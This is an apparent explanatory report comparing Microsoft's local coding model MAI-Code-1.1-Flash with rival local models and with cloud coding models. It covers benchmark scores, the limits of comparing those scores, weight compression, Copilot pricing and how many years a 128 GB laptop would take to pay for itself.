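In Alibaba Cloud's tests, Gemma 4 31B solved 52.0% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified and Gemma 4 26B solved 17.4%. On SWE-Bench Pro, they solved 35.7% and 13.8%. The dense 31B model therefore looks like a much better use of 17 GB.

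The gap between Alibaba's own models was much smaller. Its dense Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, according to Alibaba Cloud, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 3 billion active weights, scored 73.4%. So the mixture-of-experts design alone can't explain the result for Gemma. The smaller Gemma may have had trouble with the tools in Alibaba's harness, or Google may have trained it less for this kind of work.

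Developers sometimes estimate the size of the dense model that would match a mixture of experts by taking a geometric mean:

$$\text{equivalent size} \approx \sqrt{\text{total weights} \times \text{active weights}}$$

This gives about 26 billion for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, 31 billion for Laguna S 2.1, and 10 billion for both Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But Gemma scored 17.4% and Qwen 73.4% on the same benchmark, so the rule is a poor guide to how well a model codes, and training seems to matter much more.

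Newer training can reverse the ranking. The Qwen4 mixture of experts scored 61.8% on DeepSWE 1.1, a set of long software tasks, compared with 42.2% for the dense Qwen3.8-27B. 智东西 reports that it also led on 10 of the 12 benchmarks in the comparison. The Qwen4 model reads about 1.9 GB of weights per token at 4 bits, the same as the estimate for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, but takes up less than half as much memory. It is probably the better of the two Qwen models for a PC with 64 GB, although few people have had time to test it independently.

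### Compressing further instead

A medium-sized model can also fit on a small PC if its weights are stored in fewer bits. PrismML's Bonsai 27B takes up 5.9 GB at 1.71 bits per weight. A weight with three possible values, such as −1, 0 and 1, needs at least $\log_2 3$ ≈ 1.585 bits. Adding a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights brings the total to 1.71, so Bonsai probably uses a format of this kind.

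The small file also makes a dense model faster. Reading 5.9 GB per token limits RTX Spark to about 51 tokens per second, compared with 18 for a 17 GB model. The weights would fit on an 8 GB graphics card, but not together with a long context. If Bonsai's cache is as large as the one Migdał measured for Qwen3.8-27B, 32K tokens would take another 2.3 GB.

It is less clear how well such a model can work as an agent. Kim's 2-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B solved a quarter fewer DeepSWE tasks than the full model.

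The fairest comparison for Bonsai would be an ordinary model that fits in the same 5.9 GB, which at 4.5 bits per weight has about 10 billion weights. Compressing a 27-billion-weight model this far is worthwhile as long as it still performs better than the 10-billion-weight model.

At 1.71 bits, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash would shrink to about 29.5 GB and fit on a PC with 64 GB. Microsoft chose to keep more precision, which requires more memory. Vijayan and colleagues write that "smaller is not automatically better" and present the choice as a balance between quality, memory and speed.

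### Which scores can be compared

Terminal-Bench 2.1 looks like the best basis for comparison, since MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Laguna S 2.1 all have scores on it. Qwen3.8-27B scores 10.1 points higher than Microsoft's model, a difference of about nine of the 89 tasks.

But when Kim ran the full Qwen3.8-27B model in Anthropic's Claude Code, it scored 62.6%, almost the same as Microsoft's 62.9%. Kim left out seven of the tasks, which could explain part of the drop from 73.0%, and the harness, time limits and other settings probably explain the rest. A change of setup can therefore move a model's score by about as much as the gap between Qwen's 73.0% and Microsoft's 62.9%.

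However, Migdał reproduced Alibaba's figure with both the full model and the 17 GB version, using a three-hour time limit and the model's highest reasoning effort. Buyers of a 24 GB card therefore have independent evidence about the compressed file they would use. There is no such evidence for Microsoft's compressed model.

Reasoning effort affects the results too. Qwen3.8-27B writes out long reasoning before it answers, and its default effort setting is the highest of three levels. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, the model produced 160 million tokens on the firm's benchmarks, compared with a median of 43 million for similar models. In Migdał's science tests, the effort setting changed the score far more than 4-bit compression did.

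If Qwen wrote 3.7 times as many tokens per Terminal-Bench 2.1 task as Microsoft's model, the ratio of 160 million to 43 million, it would need almost 24 minutes per task on a PC at 44.3 tokens per second, compared with about 5.5 minutes for Microsoft's model. Nobody seems to have measured the actual ratio between these two models. Lowering the effort may not save time, because the Qwen team warns that it can lead to more failures and retries.

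Other figures are even less comparable than they look:

- **Terminal-Bench versions.** Qwen4-35B-A3B scored only 21.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1. That doesn't make it worse than models with 60% or 70% on version 2.1, since it beat Qwen3.8-27B on the newer version.
- **SWE-Bench Pro.** Qwen3.8-27B scored 61.7% in Claude Code, and Microsoft's June model scored 51.2%. The Qwen team had corrected faulty tasks before its test, so the two models didn't face quite the same benchmark.
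- **Vision2Web.** Qwen's 62.9% is an average over three categories of web development. Microsoft's 11.5% covers only Level 3, the complete websites.
- **The Artificial Analysis index.** Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on version 4.1.1 of the index, but 智东西 reports a score of 20 in December. The model hadn't become worse. Artificial Analysis had changed the index.

Scores that a company reports for a competitor's model need extra caution. Muse Glimmer's 51.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 appears in Alibaba's table, and DataNorth points out that Alibaba had an interest in the result, though Alibaba also published its settings. Poolside used the highest score it could find for each competitor from the maker, the benchmark's leaderboard or Artificial Analysis, which is generous to the competitors but mixes scores from different harnesses. Poolside also averaged four attempts per Terminal-Bench task and published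 a record of every attempt, so outsiders can check how Laguna reached its answers.

Some tests are too easy to show which models are better. Gemma 4 31B and 38 other models scored 100% on SvelteBench, which tests code for the web framework Svelte. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.9%, though few people would consider it worse at coding than Gemma.

Small tests can also penalize a model for the wrong thing. The Qwen coding model that Bartlett tested initially came last. Bartlett then read its answers, and the model tied for first in a re-test.

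The most trustworthy comparisons are between models that one company made and tested in the same way, such as the two Qwen models on DeepSWE 1.1. That comparison is good evidence of progress from one Qwen model to the next, but it doesn't show how Microsoft's model ranks against either of them.

### Tests on the same machine

No one seems to have published a test comparing MAI-Code-1.1-Flash with a rival local model on the same PC. The nearest evidence comes from separate tests on the RTX Spark chip, where Microsoft's model generated 51.12 tokens per second with a 120K-token input and Qwen3.8-27B generated 44.3 with about 100K tokens.

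Microsoft's model leads by only about 15%, even though Qwen reads roughly ten times as much weight data per pass. Speculative decoding helps Qwen, a dense model, more, and the longer input puts Microsoft's model at a disadvantage. The Qwen test also used a different machine, a laptop with 64 GB of memory, which is too little for Microsoft's model.

A useful test would run both models in Copilot on one 128 GB PC, with the same tasks and time limit, and record tasks solved, tokens used and total time. It would also need a second harness, because Microsoft trained its model for Copilot.

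### Choosing the model and the harness separately

The companies differ in how closely they tie a model to their own software. Microsoft trains its coding model for one harness, which Xu describes as a way to improve quality and efficiency. Poolside writes that Laguna XS 2.1, a smaller relative of Laguna S 2.1, "performs at its best in our coding agent", although developers can use the weights in other tools. The Qwen team instead advertises broad support for popular harnesses. That should make Qwen models safer to move between programs, though it doesn't guarantee good results in Copilot.

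Google offers local models in Antigravity, its toolkit for coding agents. It also publishes the Gemma weights, so developers can run Gemma in other programs, such as Ollama.

Apple's 20-billion-parameter system model is a general-purpose model that is part of the operating system, like Microsoft's Aion models in Windows. At 4 bits per weight, it would take up about 10 GB, a fifth of the space Microsoft's coding model needs.

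Copilot's command-line tool also works with Ollama and other local programs, so a developer can use Copilot's harness with a model other than Microsoft's. For example, the sales-report job could run with Qwen3.8-27B on a desktop PC with a 24 GB graphics card.

The replacement won't have been trained with Copilot's tools. Microsoft AI describes MAI-Code-1.1-Flash as the on-device option for Copilot's router, so developers will probably have to select any other local model by name. They also have to set the context length themselves and leave enough memory for the cache.

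## How it compares with cloud coding models in ability and cost

The leading cloud models are much better at coding than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, and some small cloud models now cost less per token than Copilot's cloud version of it. Running the model locally avoids Copilot's charges, but those charges are so low that a developer who bought a 128 GB laptop only to run the model would need roughly four to nine years of heavy use to recover the laptop's price.

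### Scores on shared benchmarks

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash shares few benchmarks with the current large models. The best one for comparison is Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the full-precision model scored 62.9% in August. A dash in the table means there seems to be no published score.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | SWE-Atlas | Terminal-Bench 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 62.9% | – | – | – |
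| MAI Code 2 | 84.6% | 73.2% | 43.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.7% | 69.0% | 57.5% | 65.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | – | 65.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (local) | – | 61.8% | – | 21.2% |

*Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists the scores for MAI Code 2 and Opus 5.5 on the first three benchmarks. Microsoft ran those tests itself in Copilot's command-line tool, with the models at their highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra's score is from the benchmark's archived leaderboard. The 65.8% for the two Claude models follows from GitHub's November results for Copilot Fusion.

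MAI Code 2 scores 21.7 points higher than the August model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a difference of about 19 of the 89 tasks. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, though Microsoft may have changed its settings between the two tests.

Fable 5.2 has no score on version 2.1, but it tied with Opus 5.5 on version 4.1, so it is probably also well ahead of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. GitHub added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to Copilot on November 17. Neither seems to have a score on a benchmark with results for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, but their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was already 24.5 points ahead of Microsoft's model.

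The comparison with cheap models is less clear. *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Microsoft's averages over the first three benchmarks in the table: 61.0% for MAI Code 2 Flash, 55.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 53.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash has been tested on only one of the three, so these figures don't show whether Haiku 5.5 is better or worse.

MAI Code 2 Flash's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 can be guessed from its average, since its three scores must add up to 183. If it did no better than MAI Code 2 on DeepSWE 1.1 and SWE-Atlas, those two scores total at most 116.3, so it scored at least 66.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It therefore probably beats the model it replaces, though perhaps not by much.

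All of these comparisons use the cloud version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, and the compressed one may be somewhat weaker.

### MAI Code 2 and its cost claims

Microsoft released MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash in Copilot on November 17, less than six weeks after the PC version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) describes them as models for everyday work in companies. GitHub offers MAI Code 2 only on paid plans, but Free and Student users can select the Flash model by name, which they couldn't do with version 1.1.

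Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a PC version of either model. TrustList's *MAI Code 2* names five other platforms where Microsoft plans to offer MAI Code 2, including OpenRouter and OpenCode, but no download for PCs. Aleinikov also mentions "MAI Licensed Weights" for enterprise customers. The name suggests that some companies will be able to run Microsoft's models themselves, but not that individual developers will get a free download for their laptops.

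On its product page, Microsoft advertises MAI Code 2 as having 96% of Opus 5.5's performance at 5% of the cost. The 96% figure compares their average scores on four benchmarks, which are 63.2% for MAI Code 2 and 65.3% for Opus 5.5. The benchmarks are the three in the table and FrontierCode, where MAI Code 2 scored 52.0% and Opus 5.5 scored 56.0%.

According to 吴, a task cost an average of $0.309 with MAI Code 2, $0.761 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 with Opus 5.5. Aleinikov points out that Microsoft is charging half price for MAI Code 2 until May 17, 2027. At full price, it would cost $0.618 per task, still only about 10% as much as Opus 5.5 but 81% as much as GPT-6.1 Sol.

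The lighter model costs $0.052 per task at its discounted price, which is 65% of GPT-6 Luna's cost. At full price, which is double, it would cost 30% more than Luna.

These are Microsoft's own results, and Aleinikov notes that Artificial Analysis had not yet listed the model. They still show anyone considering the local model how quickly the cloud alternative improved after Microsoft froze the weights that run on the PC.

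### Which tasks suffer most

A small model probably falls furthest behind on work that requires understanding a whole codebase. Even MAI Code 2, a much stronger Microsoft model, has trouble with this kind of work. It beats Opus 5.5 by 5.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but trails it by 14.4 on SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov says tests complex, repository-scale tasks. There is little reason to expect MAI-Code-1.1-Flash to do better.

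Very long agent sessions are another weak area. According to TrustList's summary, Microsoft says it hasn't yet tuned the MAI Code 2 models for "very long-horizon agent work". Compression can make this weakness worse, as it did with some of the 3-bit files in Kim's comparison.

The gap can also vary widely between tests that both look like agent work. The local model Qwen4-35B-A3B trails Opus 5.5 by about 7 points on DeepSWE 1.1 but by almost 45 on Terminal-Bench 4.1. Different companies ran these tests in different harnesses, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A good score on one benchmark of long tasks is therefore weak evidence that a local model can replace a leading cloud model in general.

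Small models can do very well on narrow, repetitive work. Microsoft quotes a company that develops automated-driving software and trained MAI Code 2 Flash further on its own past fixes for MISRA, a coding standard for the car industry. Among cases where people had needed to rework fixes from the company's usual frontier models, the small model produced a ready-to-merge fix 44% of the time, at less than a tenth of the cost. This is a customer's endorsement on a sales page, and the model was tuned on that customer's data, but the result fits the general pattern.

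In the sales-report program, the local model could reasonably be used to remove an unused import, since the tests will catch most mistakes. A cloud model would be better for moving the whole program from files to a database. Microsoft is fairly modest about this in its own marketing. Millward reports that it presents RTX Spark PCs as offering last year's frontier capabilities.

### What Copilot charges

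Copilot bills for three kinds of token. *Input* tokens are the text sent to the model, *cached input* tokens are the part of that text the service has already processed, and *output* tokens are what the model writes. GitHub's *How model pricing works* gives the price of each per million tokens. Aleinikov gives the input and output prices for MAI Code 2, but not the cached input price.

| Cloud model | Input | Cached input | Output |
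|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100K input tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, above 100K | $0.50 | $0.05 | $2.50 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| MAI Code 2, until May 17, 2027 | $0.50 | – | $2.50 |
| MAI Code 2, afterwards | $1.00 | – | $5.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
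| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table also have a charge for writing text to the cache. The November version of the list doesn't yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, so the table shows their predecessors. Some OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Luna, cost more for inputs over 272K tokens, which is beyond the limit of Microsoft's model.

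In June, GitHub charged $0.75 for input, $0.075 for cached input and $4.50 for output with MAI-Code-1-Flash. Each price is 73% lower for version 1.1, which is the basis for Microsoft AI's claim of "a quarter of the cost". Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna have since been priced lower still, at half of version 1.1's input price and 42% of its output price. For prompts above 100K tokens, however, Haiku is more than twice as expensive as Microsoft's model.

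That price step may help explain why Haiku 5.5 cost about three times as much per task as GPT-6 Luna in Microsoft's tests, although both have the same basic prices. Haiku may have often crossed the 100K limit, or it may simply have used more tokens.

Copilot converts these charges into *AI credits* worth one cent each. Every individual plan includes an allowance of credits, while business plans pool their users' allowances. Developers pay extra only after using up the allowance, and they can set a budget that stops their usage at that point. Some subscribers with older annual plans pay by the request instead, and GitHub counts each of their requests to MAI-Code-1.1-Flash as a quarter of a "premium request".

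Input tokens add up quickly over an agent's many steps. modelcompare.dev's *Inteligencia de modelos de IA* uses an example step with 12,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens. At full input price, 1,000 such steps cost $3.12. If 92% of the input comes from the cache, as in the Lenovo laptop test, the cost falls to $1.13. With that much caching, a small ten-step job would cost a little over one credit.

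Local calls avoid this charge, so the claim of "zero inference charges" is accurate for them. On a small job, that saves about a cent.

### What a suitable PC costs

The Surface Laptop Ultra's advertised price of $2,599 is for a version with 24 GB of memory, less than half of what the model's weights alone take up. Windows Central's *Surface Laptop Ultra with RTX Spark preorders are live* lists the version with 128 GB of memory and 1 TB of storage at $5,899.99.

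A version with the same faster chip and storage but only 32 GB of memory costs $3,699.99, so the extra memory costs $2,200. That is the fairer figure for a developer who would buy this laptop anyway.

The Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, which also has 128 GB, starts at $5,999. Microsoft sells it only in the US, through its own website. Its price is close enough to the laptop's that the calculation below applies to both.

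Buyers may have had little choice in October. Wilson (2026) reported in *Top‑spec Surface Laptop Ultra goes out of stock during pre‑orders* that the highest-capacity laptop became unavailable on Microsoft's US store soon after orders opened. Microsoft offered up to $1,000 cash back to buyers who traded in a MacBook Pro until November 23.

### When the PC would pay for itself

The saving from local use is what the same tokens would have cost in the cloud, minus electricity. At 51.12 tokens per second, the speed Microsoft measured with a long input, a PC running day and night writes at most 4.42 million tokens. Their value at cloud prices is

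$$V = O \, p_{\text{out}} + I \left[(1-c) \, p_{\text{in}} + c \, p_{\text{cache}}\right]$$

Here $O$ and $I$ are the numbers of output and input tokens, in millions, $c$ is the share of input that comes from the cache, and each $p$ is a price per million tokens. $I$ is 88.3 if there are 20 input tokens for each output token, as in the example step. With $c$ at 0.92, the output is worth $5.30, the new input $1.41 and the cached input $1.63, for a total of $8.34 a day.

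Electricity reduces that saving only slightly. Microsoft supplies the laptop with a 140-watt power adapter. Drawing 140 watts for 24 hours would use 3.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 60 cents at an assumed 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. Real use is probably lower, since the graphics chip in the Lenovo test averaged 41 watts.

The table adds a heavy user, whose PC generates tokens for eight hours a day, and a light user, whose PC does so for half an hour. Both users work 250 days a year. The light user's PC generates about 92,000 tokens a day, enough for ten average SWE-Bench Verified tasks.

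| Use | Cloud charges avoided per day | Saving after electricity | Payback on the $5,900 laptop | Payback on $2,200 of extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day and night, all year | $8.34 | $7.73 | 2.1 years | 9 months |
| Heavy | $2.78 | $2.58 | 9.2 years | 3.4 years |
| Light | $0.17 | $0.16 | 146 years | 55 years |

The first row is a maximum that no one will reach, because an agent also has to read prompts, run tests and wait for instructions. The light user may save nothing, because cloud charges of 17 cents a day come to less than $4 a month, which the plan's included credits might cover.

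The heavy user's payback time depends on prompt length. With 12,000-token prompts, the PC should generate text faster than it did in Microsoft's 120K-token test. If it were twice as fast, it would pay for itself in about 4.4 years. With 120,000 input tokens at every step, each step would cost much more in the cloud, but the PC would spend half its time processing input, and the payback time would be about 4.2 years.

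The result is similar for real agent work. The 33-minute Lenovo session used 2.3 million input tokens. At the cloud price of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, it would have cost at most 20 cents, even if the model had written 51 tokens per second throughout. Eight hours of the same work would cost at most about $2.92.

The result depends even more on which cloud model the laptop replaces. At the same token counts, a heavy user of Opus 5.5 would pay about $44 a day before cache-writing charges. If a local model could do all of that work, the savings would cover the price of the laptop in just over six months. But the same developer could save 94% of the bill by switching to the cloud version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, without buying a laptop. For a heavy user of GPT-6 Luna, the savings from going local would take more than 20 years to cover the laptop's price.

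### Arguments for and against buying one

The long payback times look optimistic because cloud prices are falling. Anthropic charged $1 per million input tokens for its small model Haiku 4.5 and 10 cents for Haiku 5.5, and Microsoft cut the price of its own small model by almost three-quarters in ten weeks. The heavy user in the table avoids about $695 of cloud charges in the first year. If prices then halved every year, the total saving would never exceed $1,390, which is less than the extra memory costs.

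Cloud prices can also rise. MAI Code 2 will double in price next May, and GitHub's list showed the price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon doubling on December 1, when its promotion ended. Developers can avoid such increases by running a model on their own PC, at least for work the local model can do.

The developer's time is worth far more than the tokens. If an hour of work costs $60, one minute of waiting costs a dollar, about six times what the light user saves in a day. A local model that takes two minutes to process a long prompt, or makes one extra mistake, can cost more than it saves.

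The PC's other uses are a strong counterargument. Microsoft also sells the Surface Laptop Ultra for video editing, 3D design and games. Someone who needs 128 GB for that work pays only for electricity to run the local model, so even a small saving is a gain. The machine can also run better local models when they come out, so its value doesn't depend on how long Microsoft supports this one.

Local use also has no quota. Pavan Davuluri, who heads Windows at Microsoft, calls this "unmetered intelligence", according to Millward. A developer can leave an agent searching for unused code overnight without checking a budget. However, the PC's speed still limits the work, and the cloud can run many agents at once.

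Buyers whose client contracts forbid sending code to an outside service can't use a cloud model, however cheap, so their only options are a local model or no AI. For them, $5,900 may be reasonable, but they should compare MAI-Code-1.1-Flash with other local models like Qwen4-35B-A3B, which need much less memory and come with a clear license.
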